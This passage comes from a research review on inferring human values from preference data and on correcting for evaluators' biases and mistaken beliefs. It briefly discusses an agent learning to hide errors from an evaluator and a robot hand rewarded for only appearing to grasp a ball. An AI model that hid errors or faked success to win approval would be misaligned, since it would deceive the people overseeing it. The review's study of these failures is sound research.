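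A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believes could only partly correct for those beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, her ratings determine only their average value, which is 10. Her ratings fit a value of 10 for each case, but they also fit 20 for hiding errors and 0 for not hiding them, which would teach the agent to hide errors. In other cases her ratings contain enough information. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations in which ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that allowed for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. They also prove that where no such ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior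 for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how to describe such beliefs formally.

### Small mistakes about the planner

Other small mistakes about the planner can have much worse effects. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all possible behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in opposite orders. They prove that for any planner under which behaviour changes smoothly with preferences, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted behaviour can lead to a distance close to 1 between the inferred and true reward functions.

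This can happen when a preference is weak. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator who values review A 0.01 more than review B picks A 50.25% of the time. If she values B more by the same amount, she picks A 49.75% of the time. A bias that moves her choices by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal matters little if she barely cares, and the scale that Skalse and Abate use does not account for how much she cares. But strong optimisation can turn even a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour, as Shapira and colleagues' formula shows.

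Skalse and Abate also consider a mistake about how much someone cares about the future. Suppose £105 next year is worth the same to her as £100 now. A loan on those terms is worth nothing to her, whether she borrows £100 or £1 million, so an observer cannot tell from her choices whether such loans are part of her situation. An observer who thinks £104 next year is worth £100 to her now would count the smaller loan as a loss of about £1 and the larger one as a loss of about £9,600. In that observer's calculation, a large enough loan would outweigh everything else that matters to her. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The same is true of errors about what she expects her actions to lead to.

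If the observer misjudges how noisy a person's choices are, the error does no harm, because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A developer can therefore safely guess the amount of noise, but not the bias.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that some would disappear if the observer could rule out certain reward functions in advance. They advise developers to check inferred preferences carefully and combine them with other evidence. The results also imply that fitting a planner closely to behavioural data does not guarantee nearly correct values.

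### Pooling different people

So far the choices have come from one person, but reward models learn from many people's choices, usually without a record of who made each choice or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information *hidden context*. It includes an evaluator's income, the instructions she followed and any error in her reasoning.

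They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, rather than by how much good they do. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose information about grants for poorer students is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it, and the other 80% would each gain 1 from reading something else. The grant information does more good on average (2.0 against 0.8), but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training removes it.

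The reward model's ranking of two options can also depend on which other options are included. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three reviews in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If they compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most evaluators prefer A, and it would have put A first if C had not been included. The majority could restore A to first place by pretending to rank B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

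Their remedy is a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On a dataset that mixed ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the range showed where the two aims conflicted. A wide range shows that evaluators disagree, but not whether they have different values, as Anna and Ben do, or someone misread a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly cautions that although training on human feedback can produce useful systems, the learned reward depends on how developers combine people's choices and which comparisons they collected.

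### People who are still finding out what they want

Most of these results assume that people already know their preferences. But someone choosing films may have to watch several kinds before discovering that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself.

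How much a person's choices reveal about her values depends on how she learns. If an observer knows only that her choices become, on average, nearly as good as the best option, the observer can learn which option is best and nothing more. Someone who always watches thrillers may like comedies almost as much or may hate them, and her choices are the same either way. The observer can predict her favourite by copying her last choice.

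An observer can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes, provided she chooses worse options less often. Suppose she settles into choosing thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and documentaries 10%. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, thrillers are worth 1.25 more to her than comedies, and comedies 0.69 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate as she learns, as long as she keeps choosing every option sometimes. They have only conjectures for two other ways of measuring the observer's error.

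This guarantee holds only if her own estimates approach the truth, so it excludes people caught in the confirmation trap that Biechy and colleagues describe. It also requires fixed preferences for her to discover. If Ben had no settled view about false alarms before anyone asked him, there is no preference for his answers to converge on.

### Whether decomposition supplies the missing assumption

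A decomposition protocol also contains a normative assumption, because it specifies which judgements count. In the debate proofs, for example, the right answer is defined as the one that follows from people's judgements of small steps. If someone's overall verdict conflicts with those judgements, the verdict is considered the mistake.

This is enough to choose between the four explanations of Carla's choices. Suppose she picks the longer answer overall but, when asked separately, marks it as inaccurate, marks the shorter one as accurate and says that accuracy matters most. If we treat these smaller judgements as sincere and competent, we can conclude that she wants accuracy and that length misled her. We can also rule out the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she picks.

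Separate questions also measure part of the planner directly. Once the developer knows that Ben believed there were 60 false alarms for each death prevented, they can infer from Ben's rejection of the screening review that his limit is below 60. A few more questions with other figures would narrow down the limit.

For factual sub-questions, researchers can test the assumption by comparing people's answers with reference answers. It sometimes fails, as when crowdworkers looking only for factual errors missed most of the errors in confident answers. Sub-questions about values have no reference answers. A bias that evaluators share on those questions counts as part of their values by definition.

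The choice of split is equally hard to justify from behaviour. The patient gave the harms of screening 40 points as one item but 60 as three. Two protocols that both trust small judgements but split the harms differently would therefore assign her different values, and none of her choices can show which protocol is right. Asking her to decide may not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Defining her values as what she would say without her limitations doesn't help either, because somebody must first decide which of her habits are limitations.

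Comparing several reasonable splits shows only how much the answer depends on which one is chosen. Where the answers differ, people have to choose a split for reasons outside the data. The Denver council accepted a bullet chosen with equal weights, which was a good reason to use those weights but not evidence that they matched anyone's values.

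## Experiments that model the evaluator's biases

Several groups have tried to infer what people want by allowing for their biases, instead of assuming that they make only random errors. Most of the tests use simulated people, because researchers set the simulated people's values and can check the inferred values against them.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They built a model that allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which people overvalue whatever they can have soon. Someone with this bias may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Something worth $U$ after a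 delay of $d$ feels worth

$$\frac{U}{1+kd}$$

now, where $k$ is the strength of the bias.

In one case, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. She had passed up an identical doughnut shop closer to where she started. Her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, or if she wanted the café and stuck to her plan. Discounting can explain it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the doughnuts are worth 10 to her, the café is worth 18, and $k$ is 1.

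| Where Alice is | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 10/5 = 2.0 | 18/7 = 2.6 |
| One step from the shop on her route | – | 10/2 = 5.0 | 18/4 = 4.5 |

She sets out for the café because it seems best from a distance, and gives in when the doughnuts are one step away. With these distances, the café must be worth between 17.5 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked on to the café. Someone with the same preferences who foresaw the temptation would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

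The model works backwards from the observed route, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness that make that route likely.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human observers. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, taking the long way to the café. A model without discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random mistake. The model with discounting gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 human observers, 27 (54%) also chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show which answer observers favour.

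There is better evidence that observers take biases into account. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had previously gone to the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's. Another 71 people, who did not have this information, explained the routes in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Some suggested, for example, that the walker did not know the nearer doughnut shop was open. The model's three most probable explanations were the three that people gave most often.

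The walkers were fictional, so the only human data came from the observers, whose opinions also served as the reference answer. If observers share a mistaken idea of why people give in to temptation, a model that reproduces the mistake will score well. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. The model would also misinterpret a walker whose bias it did not include, because it would have to attribute the behaviour to another bias, a preference or chance.

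*Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations, where the true values were known, to measure how much assuming the wrong bias reduces the accuracy of inferences about a person's values. Some biases made those values easier to infer if the observer knew about the bias. Wrongly assuming that people make only random errors reduced accuracy far more than changing which bias the person had. For example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead may walk to a poor reward nearby because she never noticed a better one further away. An observer who assumes she saw both will conclude that she values them about equally.

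### Learning the bias from data

Suppose a student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes she overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) joke that an AI system might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy rewriting it.

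"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tries to avoid choosing a bias in advance by training a neural network to imitate how a person plans. Behaviour alone cannot separate a person's planning from her values, so the method assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person plans nearly optimally. In the second case, the method first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts it to fit the person.

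The tests used 12 simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six made no random errors: a perfect planner, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two who overestimated or underestimated their control over where they moved. The other six were the same but also made random errors. The score is the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would earn if it pursued the inferred values.

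| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes only random errors | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the bias, some goals known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that learns the bias, with neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
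| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption, but mostly because it did not require the observer to know whether people made random errors. For people who made none, assuming perfect planning worked as well. Learning the bias helped most clearly with the two hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. Knowing some of their goals raised the score by more than 20 percentage points compared with assuming only random errors.

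Shah and colleagues concluded that learning helped less than using a neural network hurt, because the network can only approximate planning. For the perfect planner, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learning methods scored between 86% and 89%. Their conclusion holds for people who don't make random errors, but when people did make random errors, the exact calculation did much worse than learning.

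The network with neither aid was the best at predicting behaviour but failed almost completely at inferring values, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner.

The extra assumptions may also be wrong for real people. A developer could learn evaluators' biases by giving them a known goal, such as finding the screening review with the fewest errors. But evaluators may use different shortcuts when they judge by their own values, and the biases learned from the first task would then distort what the developer infers about those values. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

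### How accurate the model must be

Skalse and Abate showed that small errors in the model of a person can cause large errors in what we infer about her values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a similarly discouraging result and an encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts but whose values are far from the inferred ones. Such a person would be very odd. She might often turn the wheel by exactly 10 degrees but hardly ever by 10.1. The proof constructs her by altering her behaviour only at the exact actions the observer saw.

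The encouraging result rules out people like this. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more valuable to someone never makes her switch away from it. If $\theta^*$ stands for her true values and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $D$ is the average divergence between her behaviour and the model's predictions, and $c$ measures how sharply the model's fit worsens as the assumed values move away from the best-fitting ones. Halving $D$ halves the bound.

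The bound can still be loose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, $c$ is at most $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that an evaluator picks a particular answer. If her preferences could be strong enough to make $p$ 99%, then $c$ is at most about 0.01 and the multiplier $2/c$ is at least 200. The condition can also fail in simple cases, such as a navigation example that Hong and colleagues give. They warn that relying on the bound when its condition fails could lead to disastrous errors that nobody notices.

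In simulations with several biases, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred values. The researchers then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes they are skilled can mistake where they were trying to land. The researchers knew the pad's true position and could check inferences against it.

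They trained a model to imitate the players and blended it, in increasing proportions, with a model of near-perfect play. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the blend came closer to the players' real behaviour, which suggests that partial progress in modelling people is useful. But every blend lay between near-perfect play and real play, so the test does not show what happens when a developer confidently assumes the wrong bias.

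### What the evaluator thinks she saw

The models discussed so far describe how people act on their own goals, but an evaluator judging an AI system may be mistaken about what the system did. In an early OpenAI experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. The approval would then count in favour of grasping the ball rather than appearing to grasp it.

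The method describes each piece of work by its features and assumes that the evaluator adds up the values of the features she believes are present. Suppose working code is worth 4 to her and a security flaw −10. She sees two working programs, each with a flaw, but notices only the flaw in the second. She rates the first program 4 and the second −6. Ordinary training would treat the first program as good. A developer who knew what she had noticed could infer from the first rating that working code is worth 4 to her, and from the second that a flaw is worth −10, so both programs are worth −6.

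If she had never noticed a flaw in any program, her ratings would be consistent with her assigning any value to flaws, including a positive one. Lang and Forré prove that a developer can recover her values in full if the combinations of features she perceives are varied enough. She can therefore make mistakes as long as the developer knows what they are. A developer who wrongly assumes that she noticed the flaw in the first program will take her rating of 4 as evidence that she doesn't mind flaws.

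Developers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs in such detail. Lang and Forré suggest using a more flexible model that can represent every combination of values and ratings that her true beliefs allow. If her ratings fit only one set of values under the flexible model, those values are correct. However, the flexible model always leaves at least as much uncertainty as the true one. They suggest building the flexible model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts that people use. The work is theoretical and includes no data from people and no test of this proposal.

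### From separate ratings to a verdict

When evaluators rate several criteria and then give an overall verdict, their answers provide some evidence of how they combine the criteria. Researchers often assume that each criterion has a fixed weight, as in the scoring formula for rubrics. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) shows how this assumption can go wrong even when the data contain no noise.

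An evaluator might approve a review only if it is both accurate and complete, so the two criteria matter equally. If she sees 10 reviews that are both, 30 that are only accurate and 10 that are only complete, the best-fitting fixed weights are 1/7 for accuracy and 3/7 for completeness. Completeness appears three times as important only because she rejected more reviews that were accurate but incomplete.

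Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on any criterion never lowers the verdict. Their method fits a rule that meets this condition to the ratings, with a penalty for departing from fixed weights, and sets the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out ratings. In simulations, the method did about as well as fixed weights when fixed weights were correct. When the verdict depended on the weakest criterion, fixed weights produced more than 13 times as much error as their method with 1,000 ratings.

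The researchers also used real ratings, including 332,349 hotel reviews from Tripadvisor with scores for six criteria. Their method reduced the error in predicting overall scores by only 12%, because people who gave identical scores on the criteria often gave different overall scores. But it removed 69% of the error that a better rule could eliminate.

Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also did not give each criterion a fixed weight. Raising one criterion's score by a point added about 0.4 points to the overall rating when the other criteria scored 1 or 2 out of 4, and about 1.2 points when they scored 3 or 4. Under a simplified model of the conference, nearly 16% of decisions would change if every reviewer combined the criteria using the shared rule.

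The reference answer for the real data was the evaluators' own overall rating. A reviewer who departs from the shared rule may have made a mistake, but may also have different values or have noticed something the criteria leave out. If reviewers generally let polished writing inflate their verdicts, the method will learn that bias too. Its one assumption, that more of a quality never hurts, also fails for qualities people want in moderation. A review can have too much detail, for example, so a rule based on this assumption would favour padding.

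### Whom to trust, discount or reverse

When several evaluators disagree, a developer could also try to learn how far to trust each one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust weight $\alpha_k$ for evaluator $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

If A scores one point more than B, an evaluator with a weight of 1 picks A 73% of the time. One with a weight of 0 picks at random, and one with a weight of −1 picks A 27% of the time. The method learns the weights and the scores together. It largely ignores the random evaluator, but it can learn from the one with a weight of −1 by reversing her choices.

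Reversing every score and every trust weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this with a *reliable-majority condition*, which requires that evaluators who share the intended goal outnumber those who consistently oppose it. Evaluators who answer at random count for neither side. Training starts with equal trust in everyone and no difference between the scores, so it moves toward the version that the larger side supports.

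All the evaluators in the tests were simulated, and the researchers set the goal used as the reference answer. With three reliable evaluators and one who opposed the goal, the method learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable evaluator and three opponents, it learned the wrong direction every time. Across mixtures of ten evaluators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered opponents and about half the time when their numbers were equal. When the method started with large random scores instead, its success rate with three reliable evaluators and one opponent fell to 36%.

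The method also trained simulated robots. On a task of sweeping an object into a target, it succeeded about 85% of the time when one of the four evaluators was an opponent. A standard method that trusted all four equally almost never succeeded.

Real evaluators rarely oppose a goal consistently. They are more likely to judge well on some questions and share a bias on others, and a single trust weight cannot represent that mix. If most evaluators prefer longer answers regardless of accuracy, the method will treat that majority as reliable and may reverse the choices of evaluators who prefer shorter, accurate answers.

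The same can happen when nobody is mistaken. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenting evaluator's votes could override a legitimate minority view. In the university admissions chatbot example, the fifth of users who need information about grants disagree with the majority whenever grants come up. If most of their comparisons concerned grants, the method could give them negative trust weights and count their votes for that information as votes against it.
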